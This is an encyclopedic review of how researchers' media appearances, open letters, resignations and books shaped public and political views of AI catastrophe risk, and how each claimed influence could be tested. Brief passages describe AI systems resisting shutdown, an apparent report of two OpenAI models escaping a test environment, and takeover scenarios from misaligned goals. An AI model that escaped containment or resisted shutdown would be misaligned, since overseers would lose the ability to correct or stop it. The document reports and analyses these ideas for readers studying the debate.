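# How researchers' media appearances have shaped public and political views of AI risk

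## The claims of influence and how each can be tested

Since the 2010s, and above all since 2023, some prominent artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have warned the public that the technology they helped to build could cause a catastrophe. They have used lectures, newspaper articles, interviews, films and open letters, and a few have resigned from AI companies to speak publicly. The two best-known documents both appeared in 2023. The pause letter, published in March by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, asked for a six-month halt to training the most powerful AI systems. The extinction statement, a single sentence published in May by the Center for AI Safety, ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Other researchers dispute the warnings just as publicly. It is hard to check how much effect this public debate had, mostly because so much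 else happened in AI in the same years. People on both sides tend to assume that the effects were large, whether good or bad.

### The danger and the disagreement

An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future; "extinction risk" covers only the dying out. "Catastrophic" is a looser word that forecasters often tie to a number of deaths. Most of the warnings are about loss of control, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For that to happen, systems would need the ability to undermine human control and a tendency to use it harmfully, and people would have to deploy them where they had the opportunity. The tendency might come from a malicious user, or from misalignment, where a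 system's goals conflict with what its developers intended. Researchers who take extinction seriously think all these conditions could plausibly be met as systems improve. Sceptics think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of debates between opposing experts, found that their disagreements about existential risk concern what causes what and what will happen, not which outcomes are desirable. Their forecasts may depend heavily on how fast AI progresses. In a panel survey from May and June 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent if progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid.

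The share of researchers who appear worried depends heavily on how they are asked. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and half answered 5 percent or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main American association, declined to take part because he thought such questions promote the idea of an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that four versions of the question drew similar answers. This addresses the concern about wording, but all four versions still mentioned extinction.

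In mid-2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 researchers who had published AI papers to say in their own words what one thing worried them most (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Only 3 percent named existential risk, and another 4 percent named alignment and control. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, no risk was among the top three concerns of more than 27 percent. These results are consistent with the 5 percent median, since someone can put the chance of extinction at one in twenty and still worry more about disinformation. But they do mean that the researchers who warn of catastrophe in public are not reporting their profession's main worry.

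### The messengers

Here, a researcher is someone who builds or studies AI systems, or works professionally on their risks, at a university, company or non-profit. This includes Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 citing his concern about AI, Yoshua Bengio, the lead author of the safety report, and Yann LeCun, who puts the probability of catastrophe at effectively zero. It excludes the physicist Stephen Hawking. Chief executives speaking for their firms are a separate group, even those who trained as scientists, like Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Audiences don't necessarily distinguish between these groups, and professors and chief executives both signed the extinction statement.

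Experts' views of AI risk vary with their jobs. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 experts and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. Asked on a five-point scale whether people overstate the catastrophic risks, safety researchers averaged 1.57 (firm disagreement), academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. Only about ten safety researchers took part, most of them from one fellowship programme, so the size of the gap deserves little weight. Its direction is unsurprising, because people who fear AI are more likely to make a career of preventing harm from it.

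The messengers also differ in what they know and what they stand to gain. Laboratory staff see systems before release, but they depend on their employer for a salary and often need its permission to speak, so a resignation can carry more weight than an interview. Academics can speak more freely but see less of the systems. Chief executives see the most and have the largest financial stake, and when they warn that their product might overpower humanity, the warning also advertises it. O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism toward anyone who assesses a technology while holding a political or financial stake in it.

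Public trust only partly follows these differences. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026*, Americans' net trust in schools and universities to use AI responsibly was −3, compared with −14 for AI companies and −28 for the federal government. But the question was about using AI, and someone may distrust a company's conduct and still believe its warnings. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* covers Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys between 2023 and 2025, in which distrust of AI scientists came mainly from a belief that AI research produces dangerous unintended consequences. Researchers who warn about AI risk argue something similar, so a successful warning could lower trust in their own profession.

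### Four claims

People who say that the warnings mattered may mean any of four things:

1. The warnings put AI catastrophe on the agenda of the public and of governments.
2. The warnings changed beliefs, so that people came to think catastrophe likelier or more urgent to prevent.
3. The warnings divided the public along party or ideological lines.
4. Companies, politicians or campaigners co-opted the warnings.

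One kind of influence can occur without another. People in a country could talk constantly about AI extinction without believing any of it, and a lobbyist can exploit a letter that hardly any voters have read.

Agenda-setting is influence over which issues people and governments think about, rather than what they conclude about them. The classic study is McCombs and Shaw's *The agenda-setting function of mass media* (1972). During the 1968 presidential campaign, they asked voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the most important issues, and the answers closely matched the previous month's news coverage. In a later overview, *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, McCombs counts more than 300 studies since then. The great majority of their comparisons between the media's ranking of issues and the public's show a correlation of 0.5 or better, where 1 would be a perfect match.

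If researchers' warnings set the agenda, coverage of AI catastrophe should jump after a letter or an interview, then more people should name AI when pollsters ask about the country's most important problem, and then legislators should begin to raise it. Something like this did happen. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes the question of extinction as having moved from the margins to mainstream scientific and policy debate.

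Coverage and concern can share a cause, which makes the influence of coverage hard to isolate. One of McCombs's examples is the Persian Gulf War, which Americans came to name as the country's most important problem after extensive television coverage, but the war itself could explain both the coverage and the concern. The counterpart for AI is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022, four months before the pause letter. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) attributes the surge of academic interest in AI's implications to that release, without mentioning warnings. The release and the warnings may also have reinforced each other. Editors plausibly wanted Hinton on air because millions of people had just tried a chatbot, and hearing him plausibly made the chatbot seem more sinister to them.

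Heavy coverage can also fail to influence the public. McCombs points to the Clinton–Lewinsky scandal, which saturated the American news without becoming the basis on which the public judged the president. In his account, people take their priorities from the news when a topic seems relevant to them and they feel uncertain about it. The correlation between newspapers' ranking of issues and voters' own was 0.68 among voters with a high need for such guidance and 0.29 among those with little need. AI catastrophe is uncertain, but it is less clear whether it feels relevant, since *Perception Gaps* also notes that most people worry more about concrete matters such as losing a job.

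A warning has to do more than attract attention to change beliefs. The relevant idea is framing, which means presenting an issue so that some of its aspects, causes or remedies stand out. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) lists four things a frame can do: define a problem, diagnose its causes, pass moral judgment and suggest a remedy. The extinction statement defines the problem as one of survival by setting AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, but it includes almost nothing about causes. Presentation alone can strongly affect people's choices. In an experiment that Entman recounts, 72 percent of subjects chose a disease programme when told it would save 200 of 600 people, but only 22 percent chose the same programme when told that 400 would die.

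If the warnings changed beliefs, people exposed to them should afterwards rate catastrophe as more likely than similar people who were not. A general rise in unease about AI is much weaker evidence, because people's own use of chatbots, widely reported accidents and fears for jobs would also produce it. The Gallup-Bentley University survey found that Americans became less favourable toward AI in 2026, especially young adults. According to Harici's *US public trust in artificial intelligence drops*, 79 percent of respondents to that poll expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over ten years. A question about overall concern does not distinguish fear of losing a career from fear of human extinction. The timing also fits poorly with warnings that peaked in 2023, because attitudes in Gallup's series had improved for two years before the 2026 reversal.

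Belief also differs from salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, for example when they vote. A voter may find a one-in-ten estimate of the chance of disaster reasonable and still choose a candidate based on their position on rents.

The claim of division needs evidence over time, because polarization is a widening gap between the views of political groups. A single poll showing that Democrats and Republicans disagree does not establish that the gap has widened. The usual mechanism is the elite cue, a signal from a politician, party or other trusted figure that people use to form their own opinion. Most people do not have the time to work out a position on misalignment, so they may adopt their political side's. Entman credits the political scientist John Zaller with the strong version of this view, in which political elites control how the public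 sees an issue and so largely determine public opinion.

If researchers' warnings caused a partisan gap in views of AI risk, the gap should open after the warnings and after party figures endorse or mock them. But politicians also send cues about regulation, China and technology companies independently of researchers. Prior attitudes to science matter too. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that AI is not a polarized issue in the United States, but that trust in scientists to keep the public's interests in mind differs by party. Supporters of the two parties could therefore react differently to a scientist's warning before any politician comments on it.

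Co-optation occurs when companies, politicians or campaigners use a warning for ends its author did not intend. Showing it requires two documents: one in which the author says what the warning was for, and another that cites it in support of something else, such as a licensing rule that would burden a company's smaller rivals. Without the first, co-optation can only be suspected. The same lobbying can also be innocent, since a firm may have wanted the rule anyway and its chief executive may sincerely believe the warning. The industry is also divided over these warnings. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) includes among the public sceptics Nick Clegg, who argued as Meta's president of global affairs that AI's existing problems deserve full attention. Co-optation is harder to show for joint letters, because the signatories may not have shared a purpose.

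### What each kind of evidence can show

Most research on attitudes to AI cannot show what caused those attitudes. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 works. Nearly 60 percent relied on surveys, 12.4 percent on survey experiments and 3.2 percent on analysis of news media.

Archives of broadcasts, articles and letters establish who said what and when, which matters because a warning cannot have caused a rise in concern that began before it. Content analysis measures how often news outlets covered a theme and how they framed it. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to extract the harms mentioned in English-language news from 27 countries, then compared their prevalence by region and by the outlets' politics. Such studies show what coverage was available to readers, but Entman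 warns that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee its influence on an audience.

Repeated polls measure the change in public opinion that media appearances might explain. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that concern about AI's risks appears to have grown in the few public surveys that repeated their questions. But comparing a poll from October 2022 with one from October 2023 could not separate the effects of ChatGPT, the pause letter, the extinction statement and a year of headlines about jobs, which all came between the two polls. More frequent polls would help, as would separate questions about extinction, jobs and disinformation, since warnings of extinction ought to change answers about extinction most.

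Survey experiments get around the problem by randomly assigning the message each respondent sees. Political scientists at the University of Zurich did this with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, showing some of them headlines about AI catastrophe and others headlines about present harms or benefits. With groups that large, a clear difference in the answers must come from the headlines. But the setting is less realistic, because respondents read something they might have scrolled past, with nobody there to rebut it. Most of them have probably also heard before that AI could be dangerous, so the experiment measures the effect of one more warning and can't measure the effect of the first.

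In a before-and-after study, researchers question the same people before and after a message, usually with no comparison group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes one conducted at a science book talk at Harvard in March 2026. People who choose to attend such a talk are not representative of the public, and some may guess which answer the organisers hope for.

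Legislative records can show that a researchers' idea reached the people who write laws. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers should report, and that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also covers it. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the US Department of Energy evaluate its likelihood. It is harder to establish how the idea reached lawmakers, because a drafter could have met it in a television interview, a lobbyist's memo or a technical paper. In California, an expert report on AI policy had used the term before the bill became law, which suggests that advice to government may have mattered more there than media appearances. Unlike the final text of a law, witness lists, hearing transcripts and successive drafts can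 narrow the possibilities.

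## Broadcasts, op-eds and open letters before ChatGPT

In two BBC radio talks in 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage (quoted in Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?*, 2021). He thought the danger was remote, but not astronomically remote. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and animals), wrote in the journal *Science* that a machine may act too fast for people to intervene, so they should be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. The warnings of the 2010s mostly repeated these two points, but came from more famous people.

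### Hawking's op-ed and interview, 2014

In May 2014, the Independent published an op-ed by Stephen Hawking, the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. The headline named only Hawking. Russell was the only AI researcher of the four.

The four wrote while a Johnny Depp film about a superhuman machine was in cinemas, and argued that dismissing the idea as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history". They said that no physical law stops matter from computing better than a human brain does, and that a machine with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve its own design until it could outwit financial markets, scientists and political leaders. They expected AI's short-term effects to depend on who controlled it, and its long-term effects on whether anyone could. The claim about physics is hard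 to dispute, but repeated self-improvement was a conjecture, which the statistician Irving Good had put forward in 1965.

They called for more research, but not for a law or a slowdown. If a superior alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades, they wrote, people would not simply promise to leave the lights on, yet the world was treating AI in roughly this way. They complained that little serious work was going on outside four non-profits, including the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had just helped to found.

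Hawking gave his better-known warning in December 2014, in reply to a BBC interviewer's question about an upgrade to the system he used to speak, which involved a basic form of AI. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he said full AI "could spell the end of the human race" because it would redesign itself ever faster and slowly evolving humans could not compete. The BBC also included a contrasting view from Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter expected people to stay in charge for a good while, but he conceded that nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than humans would help, ignore or destroy them.

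RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, carried Hawking's remark the next morning in *AI could be a 'threat to mankind'* (2014), and a day later, in *Is Stephen Hawking right?*, Dowe (2014) credited him with reviving the debate. Compared with the op-ed, the interview made a simpler claim, had a single, very famous speaker, and suggested nothing the audience could do about the problem.

### Two open letters, 2015

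The Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico in early January 2015 and published an open letter on 11 January. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), reported over 70 initial signatories. The total eventually reached 11,251. Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, listed coverage by the BBC, CNBC, Popular Science and ten other outlets.

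The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) hardly contains a warning. The signatories mentioned "potential pitfalls" without naming any, and did not use the word "extinction". They wrote that AI systems must do what people want them to do, recommended more research on making AI robust and beneficial, and attached a list of research topics.

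The letter's mild wording attracted people who later disagreed sharply, including Hinton and Bengio as well as LeCun. Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), also signed, and later refused to answer a survey about extinction. A signature on this letter is evidence that someone supported safety research, but not that they feared AI.

Four days after the letter was published, the entrepreneur Elon Musk promised $10 million for the kind of research it recommended, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. No other appearance before 2022 had such a direct result. But Musk had attended the conference and signed the letter, so the letter probably didn't persuade him to donate. More likely, the letter and the donation both came out of the conference.

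The second letter, in July, called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". It was Russell's idea, according to GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015), and he and Toby Walsh, an Australian AI professor, announced it at a conference in Buenos Aires. Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) concerned weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, such as armed quadcopters that hunt for people who match a description. The signatories thought these feasible within years. They argued that the weapons would be cheap to mass-produce, because they need no rare materials, and would end up with terrorists and dictators. They also acknowledged their own interest in a ban, since such weapons might cause a public backlash against AI in general.

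The harms described in the letter would come from people using the weapons as intended, not from a machine escaping human control, so the letter is poor evidence that its signatories worried about existential risk.

*Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) reported that more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and 11,000 other people had signed the letter at its launch. The Future of Life Institute (2015) later counted 2,981 researchers among 20,171 signatories, or about 15 percent, and the total has since passed 34,000. Audiences could easily miss the distinction between researchers and other signatories. Even Communications of the ACM (2015), a magazine for computer scientists, described the signatories as AI and robotics researchers "including visionaries such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking".

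Walsh told the same magazine that the aim was to advance talks at the United Nations, where governments had discussed such weapons that April. Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* supported the letter on the grounds that those who knew most about AI had signed it. The talks continued but had not produced a ban by the end of 2022.

### The rebuttals

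The most quoted reply came from Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google and was then chief scientist at Baidu, the Chinese search company. In a February 2015 interview, still available as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might colonise Mars in a few hundred years and overpopulation might then be terrible, he said, but nobody could do anything productive about it now. He used the line again at a conference in San Francisco (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). In a written version, *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he added that "we haven't even landed on the planet yet".

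Ng's comparison combines two claims, that dangerous AI is very far off and that early work on it is useless. He allowed that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he thought job losses were the bigger worry. His dispute with the 2014 op-ed was therefore largely about dates, because the op-ed's imagined alien message gave humanity only decades. Ng thought human-level AI would need quite different algorithms, because translation software had been trained on far more text than any human could read and still translated far worse. Today's systems are still trained on vastly more text than a person reads, but they translate very well, so that inefficiency turned out to be less of an obstacle than he expected.

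Others objected to the effects of the warnings. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, invited the public to vote for the worst anti-technology idea of 2015. ITIF (2016) announced that "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse" had won with 27 percent of the vote, ahead of nine other nominees, including campaigners for a ban on killer robots. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, argued that talk of doomsday would scare policymakers and the public into withdrawing support for AI research. His prediction about the warnings' influence held up poorly, as investment in AI grew enormously over the following years.

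Professional bodies complained about who was speaking publicly on AI risk. When the White House invited comments on AI in 2016, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the four non-profits the op-ed had praised, collected those that dealt with long-term risk in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). In its submission, the AAAI said that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, and blamed a recent book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and commentaries by prominent people from outside the field. The Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group on AI criticised the media for featuring "celebrity non-experts", and claimed that this had led parts of the public to fear superhuman AI.

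The complaint was fair about Hawking and Musk, but it left out Russell. The group also offered no evidence that the public had become afraid. The AAAI agreed with more of the warnings than its tone suggested. It wanted public funding for a discipline of AI safety engineering and asked the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could oversee them.

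### Films and the Reith Lectures

Russell turned to film in 2017 with *Slaughterbots*, a short drama about small drones that find and kill specific people. It made the July 2015 letter's case to viewers who were unlikely to read an open letter. Chris Paine's documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?*, released in April 2018, covered a much wider range of topics, including job losses, surveillance and superintelligence. Russell, Tegmark and Ng appeared in it, but news reports picked up Musk's warning that AI could become an "immortal dictator" from which humanity would never escape. Musk also paid for a weekend of free streaming. The documentary did not campaign for any single remedy.

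Russell had far more time to explain himself in the BBC's Reith Lectures, an annual series for a general audience on Radio 4 and the World Service. His four lectures aired in December 2021. He was the first computer scientist to give the Reith Lectures, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021).

Russell started from the definition, repeated in Church Times' *Radio review* (2021), that people are intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives. AI researchers applied the same definition to machines. A machine has no objectives of its own, so a designer puts one in and the machine works out how to achieve it. Russell calls this the "standard model" of AI. He objects that people are bad at stating everything they care about, and nothing in the machine's objective makes it protect whatever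 the designer left out. Greater intelligence makes this worse, because a more capable machine finds more drastic ways to achieve its objective.

Russell explained this with stories that most listeners already knew. *Guilty* (Tomorrow's Company, 2021) recounts two of them. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then could not eat or drink. The sorcerer's apprentice told the brooms to fetch water but set no limit, and nearly drowned.

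Russell's main modern example was social media, as the New Statesman (2021) described. Designers set algorithms to maximise clicks and expected them to show people more of what they already liked. Russell said the algorithms instead learned to change people, because predictable users are easier to supply with things to click on, and users with more extreme preferences seemed to be more predictable. The example suited radio because listeners did not have to imagine a robot and because the algorithms were not even very intelligent. It is weaker as evidence, since outsiders could not easily check whether the algorithms had made people more extreme or had only found those who already were.

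Russell said that if people put the wrong objective into a superintelligent machine, "we create a conflict that we are bound to lose".

The last lecture presented Russell's remedy, which Prospect sets out as three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is uncertain at first what those preferences are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. The uncertainty matters most. A machine that is sure of its objective has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. If the machine is unsure, someone reaching for the switch is evidence that it is about to do something unwanted, so allowing the shutdown serves its objective. Researchers, rather than listeners, would have to carry out this remedy, but Russell had also called for international treaties in a newspaper interview that October (reposted in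 the Michael Dukakis Institute's *‘Yeah, we’re spooked’*).

Reviewers took different things from the lectures. The New Statesman's reviewer found them "deeply terrifying". The Church Times reviewer reported Russell's assurance that a science-fiction disaster was not imminent, and discussed social media at length. Tomorrow's Company, which campaigns for responsible business, concluded that the real threat came from companies, not AI. Of these three reviews, probably only the New Statesman's would have left readers more afraid of superintelligence. Prospect's reviewer saw no particular reason to believe Hawking or Musk, since neither was an AI expert, but took Russell seriously.

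Prospect also reported an objection from the psychologist Steven Pinker. He argued that the disaster scenarios assume people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but stupid enough to give it control without testing it, and an AI brilliant enough to rearrange matter but stupid enough to misunderstand its instructions. The point about misunderstanding misses Russell's argument that a machine may understand what people want and still pursue the objective it has. The point about testing is stronger, because careful testing might well reveal a bad objective in time. Russell's social media example partly answers it, since companies released those algorithms to billions of people before anyone understood their effects.

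### Government documents

Officials had heard the warnings by 2016 but did not think they should act on them. That October the White House published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which followed five public workshops and 161 written comments. Its four paragraphs on superintelligence mention the possibility that humans end up "extinct at worst", but conclude that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy". The Council reasoned that the best near-term policies were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. It said government should tackle existing security, privacy and safety risks and fund some research on longer-term capabilities. That approach is sensible if superintelligence is a long way off, and the Council thought even human-level AI was at least decades away.

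MIRI called the result "very promising", which makes sense because the signatories of the January 2015 letter had asked only for research, and the government could agree to that without sharing anyone's fears. Bill Hibbard, who had signed the letter and written *Super-Intelligent Machines*, was less pleased. He argued in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* that the public needed education about AI and democratic control over it.

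The Council attributed the recent fears to "some influential industry leaders" and did not mention researchers. President Obama also pointed to industry, telling Wired in an interview quoted by MIRI that "all of us have spoken to folks like Elon Musk" about superintelligence. He saw some sense in watching for signs of general intelligence over the coming decades, but he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats. His remark about Musk suggests that conversations with Musk did at least as much as op-eds to bring the idea of superintelligence to the White House.

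Kayser-Bril (2026) goes further in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, writing that American documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 never list societal collapse among AI's risks. The White House report is a small counterexample. His description fits the Commission better. Its proposed AI Act of April 2021 sorted uses of AI by their danger to health, safety and fundamental rights, and applied its strictest rules to existing practices such as social scoring.

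Britain was a partial exception. The UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) was mostly a ten-year plan for skills, data and investment, but in a short passage the government said it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning misaligned AI with human-level abilities in every area. It also asked its Office for AI to coordinate how departments assess such risks. The strategy came out in September, more than two months before the BBC broadcast Russell's first lecture, so the lectures cannot have prompted the passage.

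## Open letters, resignations and films from 2023 to 2026

In his lectures, Russell left it to researchers to find a remedy, and the open letters of 2015 called for safety research and a ban on one class of weapon. In 2023 some researchers began asking AI companies to stop part of their work. The immediate cause was OpenAI's release on 14 March of GPT-4, a language model much more capable than the one behind the first ChatGPT.

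### The pause letter and its signatories

The pause letter is dated 22 March 2023, though most of the press coverage came a week later. It called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose it if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, while policymakers worked on new regulators, liability for harm and the tracking of large computing facilities.

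The signatories gave their reasons mostly as questions. They asked whether people should automate even the jobs they enjoy, develop nonhuman minds that might replace them, risk losing control of civilisation, or let machines flood the news with propaganda. Someone who worried only about propaganda could sign the letter in good conscience.

More than 1,000 people had signed the letter when the press began covering it, including Bengio, Russell, Musk and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The total later passed 30,000. The Future of Life Institute checked the early signatures poorly, and for a while the list included LeCun, who had not signed. When Musk signed, he had just incorporated his own AI company, xAI.

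No leading laboratory announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience at MIT in April that his company was not training GPT-5 at the time. He did not attribute this to the letter, which he thought lacked technical nuance.

Two MIT students, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, wrote to the first hundred signatories that spring to ask why they had signed. In *Why They're Worried* (2023), they reported that many of those who replied did not share the letter's fears of extinction. A common worry was how fast OpenAI, Microsoft and Google were competing to release systems that nobody understood well. Many doubted that a six-month pause would happen and signed to get the attention of the public and governments, which the letter succeeded in doing. The students heard from a small group of early signatories who chose to answer, so their findings may not hold for the 30,000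 who signed later. Even so, the findings make the signature count a poor measure of how many experts feared extinction.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and has written about the danger for more than two decades, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He explained why in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, published in TIME on 29 March. He expected that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth would die. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Under his proposal, countries would track every advanced chip sold and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The next day a Fox News reporter read out his prediction at a White House briefing, and people in the room laughed.

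### The researchers who objected

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that he disagreed with the letter's premise. On 7 April he and Andrew Ng argued against a pause in an online discussion. LeCun accepted regulation of products that reach the public, but saw no point in regulating research, since that is how engineers learn to make a technology safer.

He developed the argument in a BBC interview that June, calling the fear of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous". He said that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, because nobody had invented either one yet. If a design turned out to be unsafe, he said, people would not build it. This is close to Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars, but it adds a prediction about how companies behave. It assumes that engineers will notice the danger in time and that their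 employers will then stop. Many signatories doubted the second assumption, since they had signed because they were concerned about a race.

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell raised a very different objection. The pause letter's first footnote cited their critique of large language models, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), and on 31 March 2023 they published a statement rejecting this use of their work. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking synthetic media so that people can recognise it, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations.

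Gebru and her colleagues argued that the harms of AI are already here and come from the decisions of companies, which exploit workers, take data without permission and concentrate power in a few hands. They thought talk of powerful digital minds shifts the blame from the builders to the machine. They asked for laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and the design of their models. LeCun thought the pause letter would hold back a beneficial technology, whereas Gebru and her colleagues thought it exaggerated what the technology could do and excused its makers. But their disagreement with the letter over remedies was smaller than the tone suggests, because the letter had also called for regulators and liability.

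### Hinton's departure and the extinction statement

Hinton had not signed the pause letter, and he told Reuters that its demand was "utterly unrealistic". On 1 May 2023 the New York Times reported that he had left Google after a decade so that he could speak freely about the risks. He no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. He added on Twitter that he hadn't left to criticise Google, which he said had acted very responsibly.

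Hinton asked for less than Yudkowsky or the pause letter's signatories. He wanted companies and governments to put far more effort into working out how people could stay in control of AI. Interviews with the BBC, CNN and others followed within days, and one on the American programme *60 Minutes* in October. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his estimate of the chance of catastrophe as 10 to 20 percent. The estimate became one of the most repeated numbers in the debate, although Hinton has never presented it as more than a guess. He won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, which gave reporters another reason to quote him.

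On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence, 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The center said it had kept the statement short so that people who disagreed about remedies could still sign.

More than 350 people signed the statement at its launch. Hinton and Bengio headed the list, which also included Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who ran the three best-known laboratories. Unlike the pause letter, the statement makes clear which danger the signatories had in mind. Signing it also demands almost nothing of a chief executive, because "a global priority" does not commit a company to anything. Geudens (2026), in *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’*, still cited it three years later to show that the latest person to warn of extinction was hardly alone.

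### Resignations and staff letters, 2024 to July 2026

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future superhuman systems, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" in a post that drew 6.1 million views, according to Lichtenberg. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and the team's other leader, left the same week. Lichtenberg counts his departure among the warnings, but Sutskever wrote in his farewell message that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI.

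Another former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. In June 2024 he and twelve other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They mentioned human extinction among the risks, but their demands concerned employees' freedom to speak. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism and to let staff raise concerns with regulators and the public.

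Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". The letter received about a million views and 5,000 reposts in two days, by Lichtenberg's count. Sharma attributed the peril to several interconnected crises, and AI was only one of them.

That July, after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a closed test environment, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. The letter is better evidence of opinion inside the companies than any single resignation, although supporting tools for a slowdown is a much weaker position than wanting one now.

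### A book, a call for a ban and a documentary

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025, and it reached the New York Times bestseller list. Their argument starts from how companies make AI. Engineers run an automatic process that adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs look right, rather than writing a modern system's behaviour line by line, and they don't know what most of the numbers do. Training therefore rewards good behaviour, but the drives that produce it may lead the system to behave differently once it is more capable or has new options. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superhuman system with such drives would want resources that people need, and that people would have no reliable way to stop it and no second chance to try.

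Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international treaty that halts the race. They suggest a very low threshold for monitoring, so that nobody could own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without supervision. MIRI's *The Problem*, a free introduction to the same case, had been on the institute's website since February 2025. It opens with the companies' stated goal of building AI that can do anything a human can, and notes that recent progress seems to have brought this within reach.

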